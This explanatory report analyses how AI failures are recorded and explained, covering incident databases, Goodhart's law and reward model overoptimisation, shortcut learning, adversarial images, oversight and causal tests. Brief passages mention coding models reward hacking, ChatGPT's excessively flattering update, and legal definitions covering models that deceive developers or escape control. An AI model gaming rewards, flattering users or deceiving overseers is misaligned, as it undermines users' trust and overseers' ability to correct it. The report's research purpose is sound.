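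Scott and Yampolskiy call a failure accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it and negligent if somebody could. Tay's failure could be coded as negligent, because Coca-Cola's bot had failed in a similar way a year earlier, or as malicious, because the users who dictated slogans to Tay meant to do harm. The choice depends on whether the coder is judging Microsoft or the users, which the scheme doesn't settle. Preventability also depends on which tweets the coder considers, since the ones Tay echoed were easier to prevent than the ones it composed.

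A classification can also become outdated. Scott and Yampolskiy, citing a press report from May 2018, traced the fault in Uber's car to the testing stage. The full investigation later found faults in how Uber had designed the software and supervised its operators, so "design" and "operation" now look at least as accurate as "testing".

None of the four scales records a technical cause. A failure caused by a bad proxy and one caused by a missing file could receive identical codes, so even a thousand cases coded this way couldn't show whether AI failures share a cause.

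### How the AI Incident Database collects cases

McGregor modelled the database on aviation accident records and on the public register of computer security flaws. Anyone can submit a link to a published report, and editors group the reports that describe the same incident. The crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, had 18 reports by 2021. McGregor wanted several accounts of each incident because people often disagree about what happened, and also treated the number of reports as a rough measure of public interest. McGregor thanks Yampolskiy, among others, for collecting many of the incidents, so the database is not independent of the earlier lists.

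The editors' definition covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated", so they can include a case before anyone has shown that AI caused it. This helps explain the entry for the Volkswagen robot.

The database held about 330 incidents in November 2022, judging by figures in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022). Paeth and colleagues counted more than 750 in 2024. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports for March 2026. A copy taken on 17 June for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contained 1,505 incidents.

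On these figures the total has doubled about every 20 months, which looks like the trend Yampolskiy described. But the dates are when cases entered the database, not when the systems failed, and editors add old cases as well as new ones. Some of the growth also comes from volunteers, encouraged by a public leaderboard.

Even so, the AI Incident Database misses many incidents. Wang and colleagues compared it with AIAAIC, a similar collection with 2,249 records. AIAAIC had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the AI Incident Database had 16, but only six were in both. If each collection had drawn independently from the same pool of reported incidents, this overlap would imply a pool of about 20 × 16 / 6 = 53 such incidents. The two collections together had 30 of them. The estimate is rough, because both collections depend on the press and may give the same incident different titles. It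 also leaves out failures that nobody reported.

The results also depend on how cases come to light. *The Agent Incident Registry*, by Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), describes 487 records of failures and security flaws in AI agents. Overall, 38 per cent involved actual harm. The share was 89 per cent among attacks and malfunctions observed in normal use, but 2 per cent among flaws that researchers had disclosed or demonstrated. Adding another 285 records of disclosed or demonstrated flaws, with the same 2 per cent rate of harm, would lower the overall share to 24 per cent without any change in the systems.

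Large collections show what kinds of failure exist better than eight cases can, and they are big enough to check whether any kinds are missing. Wang and colleagues selected 695 incidents involving AI agents and sorted them into twelve kinds of breakdown between a system and the people dealing with it. To see what their search had missed, they checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over and found 23 more that belonged. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the relevant ones. However, all 23 fitted the existing twelve kinds.

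### Known and potential causes

Pittaras and McGregor designed the database's Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy to record technical causes. A person labelling an incident starts with the system's goal, such as translation, which is nearly always clear from the reports. They then look up earlier incidents with the same goal and use them, along with expert knowledge, to infer what methods the system used. Next, they infer the likely causes of the failure, such as unrepresentative training data. They mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain of it, or "potential" if they are less confident.

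In the first 41 incidents, experts marked 49 per cent of the labels as known and the rest as potential. The known share is probably lower for causes alone. An average incident had 7.41 labels (1.20 for goals, 2.43 for methods and 3.78 for causes), of which about 3.6 were known. If all the goal labels were known, then about 2.4 of the 6.2 labels for methods and causes were known, or 39 per cent.

The method can also lead to circular reasoning. If experts guess that one face-recognition failure came from unrepresentative data, the next person who labels a similar failure will see that guess and may repeat it. After ten incidents labeled this way, the cause will look common even though nobody has confirmed it. The "potential" mark guards against this only if people who use the data keep the two kinds of label separate.

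*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, July 2026) said that nobody had applied any of the database's taxonomies to all of its incidents. The paper gave no figures, but the claim is plausible for technical causes. In 2024, only 188 of the more than 750 incidents had labels from the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, and Krawczyk and colleagues found in 2026 that such labels were still inconsistent.

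Researchers outside the database have labelled more of its incidents. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), two people labelled all 874 incidents that were in the database on 13 January 2025, using types of failure from their study of developers' concerns. The MIT AI Incident Tracker also relabels the database's records, but its causal categories cover whether a person or an AI system was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and when it happened. Labelling every incident wouldn't solve the main problem, because everyone who labels an incident from the same news story lacks the same facts.

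Published summaries of causes also need care because the causes they list can be descriptions of the failure itself. This is mostly true of "bias", "inaccuracy" and "prediction errors", which are prominent in a word cloud of causes in *Bridging the Data Gap*. Saying that bias caused the COMPAS result, for instance, doesn't explain where the difference in error rates came from.

### What engineers' fault reports add

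*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives a better-supported distribution of causes. It covers 150 faults, each with a documented root cause analysis, in products that combine a language model with other components, such as a search index. The public records of twelve open-source projects supplied 97 of the faults, and companies supplied the other 53.

| Where the fault began | Share | Example |
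|---|---|---|
| Finding documents for the model | 25.3% | An out-of-date search index |
| Generating the answer | 20.7% | Invented facts based on irrelevant documents |
| Using other software | 19.3% | One slow service delaying the whole system |
| Coordinating the steps | 18.7% | A program retrying a failed step indefinitely |
| Passing data between components | 16.0% | Incompatible text formats |

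In 51 per cent of the incidents, the system kept passing its automatic checks while giving bad answers. Engineers took an average of 4.2 days to notice these faults, compared with 12 minutes for a crash.

Two researchers classified the incidents separately and reached high agreement, but only after two rounds of resolving their differences. At least one of their examples also seems to be wrong. Paul and Nandy say a system failed because 0.85 changed to 0.85000000000000001, but computers normally store both as the same value. The percentages are therefore best treated as approximate.

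The sample leaves out organisational failures, such as having too few staff on call. Requiring a documented root cause also skews it towards faults that engineers can diagnose. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) used a similar requirement for its detailed analysis and considered only severe incidents. Sidhu and colleagues report that people, not automatic monitors, raised the alarm in 38.3 per cent of the incidents in that study.

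The most important omission from engineering records is harm done by systems that are running normally. The unequal error rates of COMPAS, for example, would not have triggered an alert to engineers. AI failures would therefore look mostly like Knight Capital's in engineering records and mostly like COMPAS in collections of news reports.

### Why news reports seldom reveal the cause

Victims and users can tell a reporter what a system did, but the company usually holds the evidence of why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need, including logs of the system's activity, documents about its design and training, and details of the software tools it used. Public reports rarely contain this material, partly because it may include private or commercially sensitive information. The best evidence about the flash crash, Knight Capital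 and the Uber death came from official investigators with access to such records.

News reports more often describe what people did afterwards. *When AI Fails, What Works* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) searched 9,705 articles about AI incidents for responses, such as withdrawing a product or starting a lawsuit. Of these articles, 6,893, or 71 per cent, described at least one response. The articles are therefore useful for studying how organisations react, but a response may reveal little about the cause. Google, for example, removed the word "gorilla" without showing why its tagger had used it.

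Sometimes the company doesn't know the cause either. After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, OpenAI could say only that several changes, which had each seemed beneficial, "may have played a part" when combined. Paeth and colleagues add that companies may fail to keep the necessary logs or lose them, so even mandatory reporting would leave gaps.

### Legal duties to report

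California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include deaths and injuries from a model that escapes its developer's control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition. None of the eight cases would qualify, because none involved a model of this type.

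The EU's AI Act is broader. It requires serious incidents to be reported within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Its definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it could cover discrimination by a hiring tool or a risk score. The definition leaves out near misses such as the pneumonia models. The reporting requirement applies to high-risk systems, and in July 2026 the EU postponed its main rules for those systems until December 2027 or later, so the requirement may produce few reports before then.

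On the European Commission's draft form, companies would state what went wrong and the likely cause, then give a firmer answer in a final report. Most news stories lack this information, though it would still be the company's own account. The reports go to the authorities, so outside researchers will benefit only if the authorities publish them. Calculating failure rates would also require companies to disclose how much people use each system, since an incident report doesn't show how often the system worked properly.

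## Causes proposed for AI failures

Roman Yampolskiy argued that every AI system eventually fails. Other researchers have blamed objectives that only approximate what people want, training that doesn't prepare a system for new conditions, interactions among the parts of a complicated system and with the people supervising it, and decisions to use software that never worked. Yampolskiy's generalisation is very hard to disprove and doesn't identify anything that people could change. The other four explanations are more useful, but they overlap, so one failure can have several of these causes.

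### "Will eventually fail"

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker drew what they called a simple generalisation from their timeline: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." They used it to predict that joke-writing software will sometimes not be funny, that a robot exploring Mars will misjudge the ground and fall into a crater, and that AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients in ways a human doctor would not.

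Arithmetic explains why the generalisation is nearly always right. If a system has the same small chance *p* of failing each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each use, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent after a million uses and over 99 per cent after five million. The generalisation that a system will eventually fail therefore covers both one that fails once in ten uses and one that fails once in a billion. It also covers machines without AI, such as lifts and toasters.

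The word "eventually" makes contrary evidence hard to find, because a system that has worked for ten years may still fail in the eleventh. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker make a similar claim about security systems, and their advice to anyone whose system has not failed is to "just wait longer".

The arithmetic behind the generalisation assumes that the chance of failure doesn't keep shrinking. If a system has a 1 per cent chance of failing in its first year, and repairs halve that chance every year, the chance that it ever fails is under 2 per cent. The paper's introduction contains a clearer counterexample, which is that computers learned to play a perfect game of checkers in 2007. A program that plays perfectly can't make a losing move. A power cut could stop it, but the paper counts only failures that come from the system's intelligence. The generalisation is therefore probably false for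 small, completely solved problems, but it is a sensible assumption for everything else.

In 2016, two years before Reuters reported on Amazon's tool, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker wrote that employee screening software would be "systematically biased and thus hire low performers". This prediction is more specific than the generalisation and could have turned out wrong, because it names a kind of failure. But it depends on a view about how such software learns, which is not part of the generalisation. Engineers can use the generalisation as a reason to plan for failure, for example by installing a backup, but it doesn't explain why a particular system failed.

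### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a pattern seen in past data tends to break down once people use it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In AI, the measure is a proxy for the real goal, and it becomes a target mainly through training. If the law explains a failure, the system should have done well on the proxy and badly on the real goal, and the gap should have widened as the system got better at raising its score.

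*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The examples in the table are invented and concern a company that hires programmers by their test scores.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also chooses favourable errors in the score | The top scorer was partly lucky |
| Extremal | The proxy and the goal are related differently at extreme values | The very highest scorers practise puzzles and rarely write real software |
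| Causal | Someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't raise the goal | The company coaches its staff for the test, and their work is no better |
| Adversarial | Other people exploit the proxy for their own purposes | Applicants buy the answers |

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the causal variant with a wind farm whose planners choose a site for its strong wind, then build so many windmills that the wind drops. For the adversarial variant, they retell a possibly untrue story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras.

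The regressional variant can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose each candidate's score is their true ability plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with an average of zero and the same variance (a measure of spread). If a candidate scores 4, their ability and error must add up to 4. Because the two have identical distributions, each contributes half on average, so the candidate's expected ability is 2.

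Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that also covers unequal variances. When both averages are zero, it reduces to

expected true value = score × Var(true value) / [Var(true value) + Var(error)]

If the error has three times the variance of ability, a score of 4 implies an expected ability of only 1. Picking the best of 100 candidates doesn't change this calculation, although it makes a high score more likely.

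Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that it is the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' theorem. Both are right in a sense, because the company can use the theorem to avoid expecting too much of the person it hires, but not to find out which candidate is really the best. The variant is also fairly harmless, because a candidate who scores 6 has an expected ability of 3 and is still a better choice than one who scores 4.

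Pushing a measure too far does real harm only when its errors are of a different kind. Suppose an automatic marker is exact except for a bug that adds 10 points to one test in 100, and true ability again follows a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A candidate who scores 3 almost certainly has an ability of 3. One who scores 10 has almost certainly benefited from the bug and has an ability of about 0 on average, so choosing the higher score means choosing the worse candidate. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves more generally that whether pushing a measure too far is harmful or merely useless depends on how common very large errors are.

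Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect in language models. Developers often train these with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Collecting enough human judgements to check the result would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model and recorded the scores the large one gave them.

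At first both scores rose. Then the large model's score fell while the small model's score kept rising. One of their methods was to generate *n* answers and keep the one that the small model scored highest. For this method the large model's score followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β are numbers fitted to the data. The score peaks when *d* reaches α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers found the formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the problem.

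This experiment is good evidence for Goodhart's law because the researchers controlled the proxy and could measure the goal independently. Regressional errors alone can't explain the result, since under the bell-curve assumptions the true score would have kept rising. The experiment used old models from the GPT-3 family, with a neural network in place of people. But the reward hacking that testers found in coding models in 2026 shows that newer models also exploit imperfect measures.

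Blaming the proxy can easily explain too much, because nobody ever writes down a goal completely, and after any failure a critic can say that the objective left something out. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed, and the examples, such as a lucky test score and farming cobras for a bounty, have little in common. Blaming the proxy is informative only when someone can state the real goal separately and show that the system met the proxy but missed the goal. If the system also did badly on the proxy, it failed for some other reason.

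### Shortcuts and underspecification

A system is brittle if it is accurate under its training conditions but unreliable after small or unplanned changes to them. One explanation is that the system learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like.

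At least three rules fitted those training pictures: the shape, the position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in them showed which rule people had in mind. The same happens with photographs. Networks have failed to recognise cows on a beach, and have reported grazing sheep on green hills with no animals. Similarly, rats in one maze experiment seemed to tell colours apart, until the experimenters discovered that they were smelling the paint.

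Geirhos and colleagues present many failures of neural networks, including reward hacking and some unfair decisions, as symptoms of this one problem. They cite some of the cases in this report as support, but not always accurately. They write that the pneumonia network did reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all", but it still did far better than chance at hospitals it had not been trained on. They also state that Amazon's hiring tool learned from earlier human decisions, but Reuters did not report this.

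D'Amour, Heller and colleagues describe a second kind of brittleness in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Training is underspecified when it could produce many models that do equally well on the usual test. If the data forced every network to take the same shortcut, identical training should produce the same faults each time. To check this, they trained 50 copies of a standard image network on the same pictures, changing only the random numbers. They also repeated the last stage of training 30 times on a larger network that had already learned from 300 million images.

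The table gives the average accuracy for each set, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

| Test images | Standard network, 50 copies | Larger network, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

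The 50 copies scored almost the same on ordinary images, but their scores varied over twenty times as much on pixelated ones. If the scores on pixelated images followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would typically have been about 11 points apart. A copy's score on ordinary images also predicted its score on altered ones poorly, so a company that trains one network and tests it in the usual way cannot tell how well it will handle altered images.

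The problem also appeared in a system that looks for diabetic eye disease. The performance of ten versions varied more on pictures from a type of camera they had not been trained on than on the standard test. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with 50 networks because there were only 287 such pictures.

Engineers need different data when a shortcut is built into the data, as with the stars and moons. If the training is underspecified, the existing data may be enough to produce a good model, but engineers need extra tests to distinguish it from the other models the same data can produce.

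### Adversarial and fooling images

Changes to an image that are too small for people to see can make a neural network misclassify it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong answer of their choice. They succeeded with every image they tried, on every network they studied. They got one network, AlexNet, to label a varied set of pictures "ostrich", with changes averaging about 0.65 per cent of the range from black to white. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples.

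A simple classifier shows how such tiny changes can matter. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.01, a hundredth as much. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that simple classifiers like this one also have the weakness, which people often blame on deep networks.

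Szegedy and colleagues saw the same contrast with handwritten digits. Random noise that made the digits hardly readable still left about half of the answers right, while targeted changes about one-sixteenth as large made every answer wrong. Changes designed for one network also caused errors in others, at rates from 2 to 87 per cent depending on the pair of networks.

Fooling images, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune described in 2014, look like abstract patterns or plain noise to a person, but networks classify them as familiar objects with high confidence. They differ from adversarial images, which look normal to a person, who can see what the network gets wrong. Geirhos and colleagues reproduce a fooling image that standard networks label "guitar", perhaps because the networks respond to something like strings or a curved edge, even without the rest of the instrument. Yampolskiy's list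 has an entry for 2013 about networks that detected phantom objects in noise, a description that fits fooling images better than the adversarial images published that year.

These experiments are strong evidence that networks don't recognise objects as people do, but weaker evidence about accidents. Szegedy and colleagues say that adversarial images are hard to find by random sampling, so a camera is unlikely to produce one by chance. Networks may also be relying on patterns that do predict the right label. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises research by Ilyas and colleagues, which found that some patterns invisible to people predict the label correctly even in other collections of images. Networks that ignored those patterns were harder to fool but less accurate.

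Newer models have improved in some ways. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, the larger network was nearly three times as accurate on pixelated images and twice as accurate on objects in unusual settings. But its copies still differed far more on altered images than on ordinary ones. Repeating the test on today's largest models would mean training each one many times, which is probably too expensive for anyone outside the companies that build them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still treats adversarial examples as a general weakness of convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, though this is weak evidence about the large models that now handle both text and images.

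Brittle training can't explain the failure of a program that wasn't trained. It is also an easy explanation to give after a failure, because the conditions of use always differ from the training data in some way. Researchers need evidence that the particular difference mattered, such as an experiment in which they changed it and errors increased.

### Complex systems and the people who watch them

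In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents come from the way a system is arranged and not from any one faulty part. Williams and Yampolskiy apply his theory to AI. A system is complex, in Perrow's sense, when its parts affect one another in ways its operators don't expect, and tightly coupled when a change in one part quickly spreads to others. In a system with both properties, small faults can combine before anybody understands what is happening, and Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable.

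Coupling can defeat a set of safeguards even when each one seems reliable. Suppose a dangerous order has to get past three independent checks, each of which misses one order in 100. All three will miss it one time in a million. Now suppose that on one day in 100, a fault in a shared computer makes each check miss half of the orders. Over the year, each check still misses only about 1.5 per cent, so inspecting them separately would reveal little wrong. But the chance that all three miss the same order rises to about 0.01 × 0.5³, or one in 800.

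The theory predicts accidents in which each part did roughly what its designers intended, and it predicts that extra safety equipment will sometimes make things worse. Williams and Yampolskiy mention the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the operators' confusion. They warn that an AI system that explains its own faults could also add to confusion if its explanations were wrong.

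People are often the last safeguard. Williams and Yampolskiy list four things that determine whether an operator can step in soon enough:

- the delay between the AI system's output and its effect
- how much the operator can see of what the system is doing
- how often and how closely the operator pays attention
- whether the operator can correct the problem once it is visible

These conditions can fail separately. For example, an automated trading system may be easy to switch off but act too fast for anyone to notice the problem. The conditions can also affect one another, because operators pay less attention to a system and understand it less well as it does more of the work.

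In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the parts of a job they understand well enough to automate, and leave people the hardest part, noticing when something unusual has gone wrong and taking over. The person then has less practice than someone who does the whole job every day. If Bainbridge was right, adding a human supervisor protects least against rare and unfamiliar failures, which are the ones the supervisor is there to catch. The research on automation complacency that accident investigators cited after the Tempe crash supports this.

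Some organisations run dangerous systems for years without a major accident, which challenges Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable. Researchers who study these organisations credit constant training, backup equipment, and staff who share the same priorities but can act on their own judgement. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to reconcile the two views. An organisation may start out safe, then slowly drift away from its written procedures because nothing has gone wrong, leaving it unprepared when something unusual happens. The same researchers remark that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes", since an accident may be inevitable only over a period much longer than the system's working life.

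Measuring the two properties is also difficult. Williams and Yampolskiy concede that the difference between simple and complex interactions is "ultimately subjective", because a process that confuses a beginner may seem simple to an experienced operator. They say they grade coupling only as loose, medium or tight because finer grades would probably be arbitrary, but then they score it from 1 to 5. Analysts who grade a system only after it has failed are almost bound to find that it was complex and tightly coupled, so the theory is more convincing when someone graded the system beforehand.

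### Systems that never worked

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Deborah Raji, who had found the imbalance in Clarifai's training pictures, and her colleagues argue that AI systems in use often don't work at all. The four explanations so far mostly rest on the assumption that a system worked before something went wrong. Raji and her colleagues argue that companies build AI systems carelessly, use them for unsuitable tasks and advertise them deceptively. They also say that researchers, journalists and policymakers discuss whether a system is ethical without first asking whether it does anything useful. On this explanation, the decision to use the system causes the failure.

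The explanation is easy to check. If it is right, an ordinary test before release, on the task the system was sold for, should already have shown the failure, and the system should have done no better than a much simpler method. Most American reoffending scores are backed by few studies, which gives some independent support to the idea that buyers accept thin evidence.

Raji and colleagues based their account on 283 cases, which they sorted by how each system failed. Some of their categories, such as design mistakes and lack of robustness, overlap with the explanations based on proxies and brittle training. The overlap is reasonable, because a company can decide to release a system with a bad objective, but it means their cases don't provide separate evidence for each explanation.

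"Works" is also hard to define, because whether software works depends on the cost of a mistake and on what its users would otherwise have done. Suppose an office uses software to process 10,000 forms, saving £2 on each. The software gets 1 per cent of them wrong, and each mistake costs £500. The office saves £20,000 but loses £50,000, so the software seems to do more harm than good, even though it is 99 per cent accurate. But if the clerks it replaced got 0.8 per cent wrong, the software adds only 20 mistakes, which cost £10,000, and the office is £10,000 better off.

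The decision to deploy a system is a weak explanation for its failure, because every system that fails in use was first put into use. The explanation is informative only when the people who made the decision had evidence that the system didn't work, or could reasonably have obtained it. Even then, it explains why people were exposed to a bad system but not why the system was bad.

### Would changing it have prevented the failure?

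A factor is a cause of a failure if changing that factor alone would have prevented it. Lawyers use a similar rule, called the but-for test. To apply this definition, an investigator must specify the change. For example, "a better objective" is too vague to test, but "a reward for finishing the race and none for hitting targets" is specific enough.

One example is the spam filter that learned from night-time junk mail to rely on the hour a message arrived, and then rejected genuine orders from Singapore. Suppose nobody looked in the junk folder and the company lost an order.

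| Explanation | Change | Would it have saved the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything fails eventually | None specified | Can't be tested |
| Bad proxy | Experts label every training message correctly | No, because the junk would still have arrived at night |
| Brittle training | Add honest messages that arrived at night | Yes, probably |
| Poor oversight | An employee reads the junk folder every day | Yes |
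| Decision to deploy | Test the filter on mail from Singapore before using it there | Yes, if the company acted on the result |

The order was lost only because three things happened together: a filter relied on the hour, a company used it in Singapore without testing it, and nobody read the junk folder. Removing any one of them would have prevented the loss, so each counts as a cause. It therefore makes no sense to call the training 50 per cent responsible and the oversight 30 per cent. If analysts count causes this way across 100 failures, the total can easily exceed 100.

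Williams and Yampolskiy prefer to study the properties of a whole system "instead of seeking a root cause". The rule is compatible with that because it doesn't require a failure to have a single root cause. A property such as tight coupling can also pass the test if someone can say how to loosen the coupling.

Without restrictions, the rule admits too many factors. The company would also have kept the order if it had never opened an office in Singapore, but nobody would call opening that office a mistake. The change should therefore be one that somebody could reasonably have made beforehand, with the information then available, without giving up the system's purpose.

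In other cases the rule leaves out some causes. Suppose the filter had also blocked every message from a foreign address. Correcting the training alone would not have saved the order, and neither would removing the block alone. Under the rule, neither fault would count as a cause, although together they guaranteed the loss. When two faults could each have caused the failure, the analyst has to consider correcting both at once and count them as a joint cause.

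Every explanation of what caused a past failure is an estimate, because nobody can rerun the event. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one factor and keep the rest the same, as researchers did when they retrained X-ray networks with equal rates of pneumonia at each hospital. A simulation of the original event is weaker evidence, particularly if the company responsible ran it. Reasoning from a description of how the system worked is weaker still, but for many well-known failures, people outside the company have no other method.
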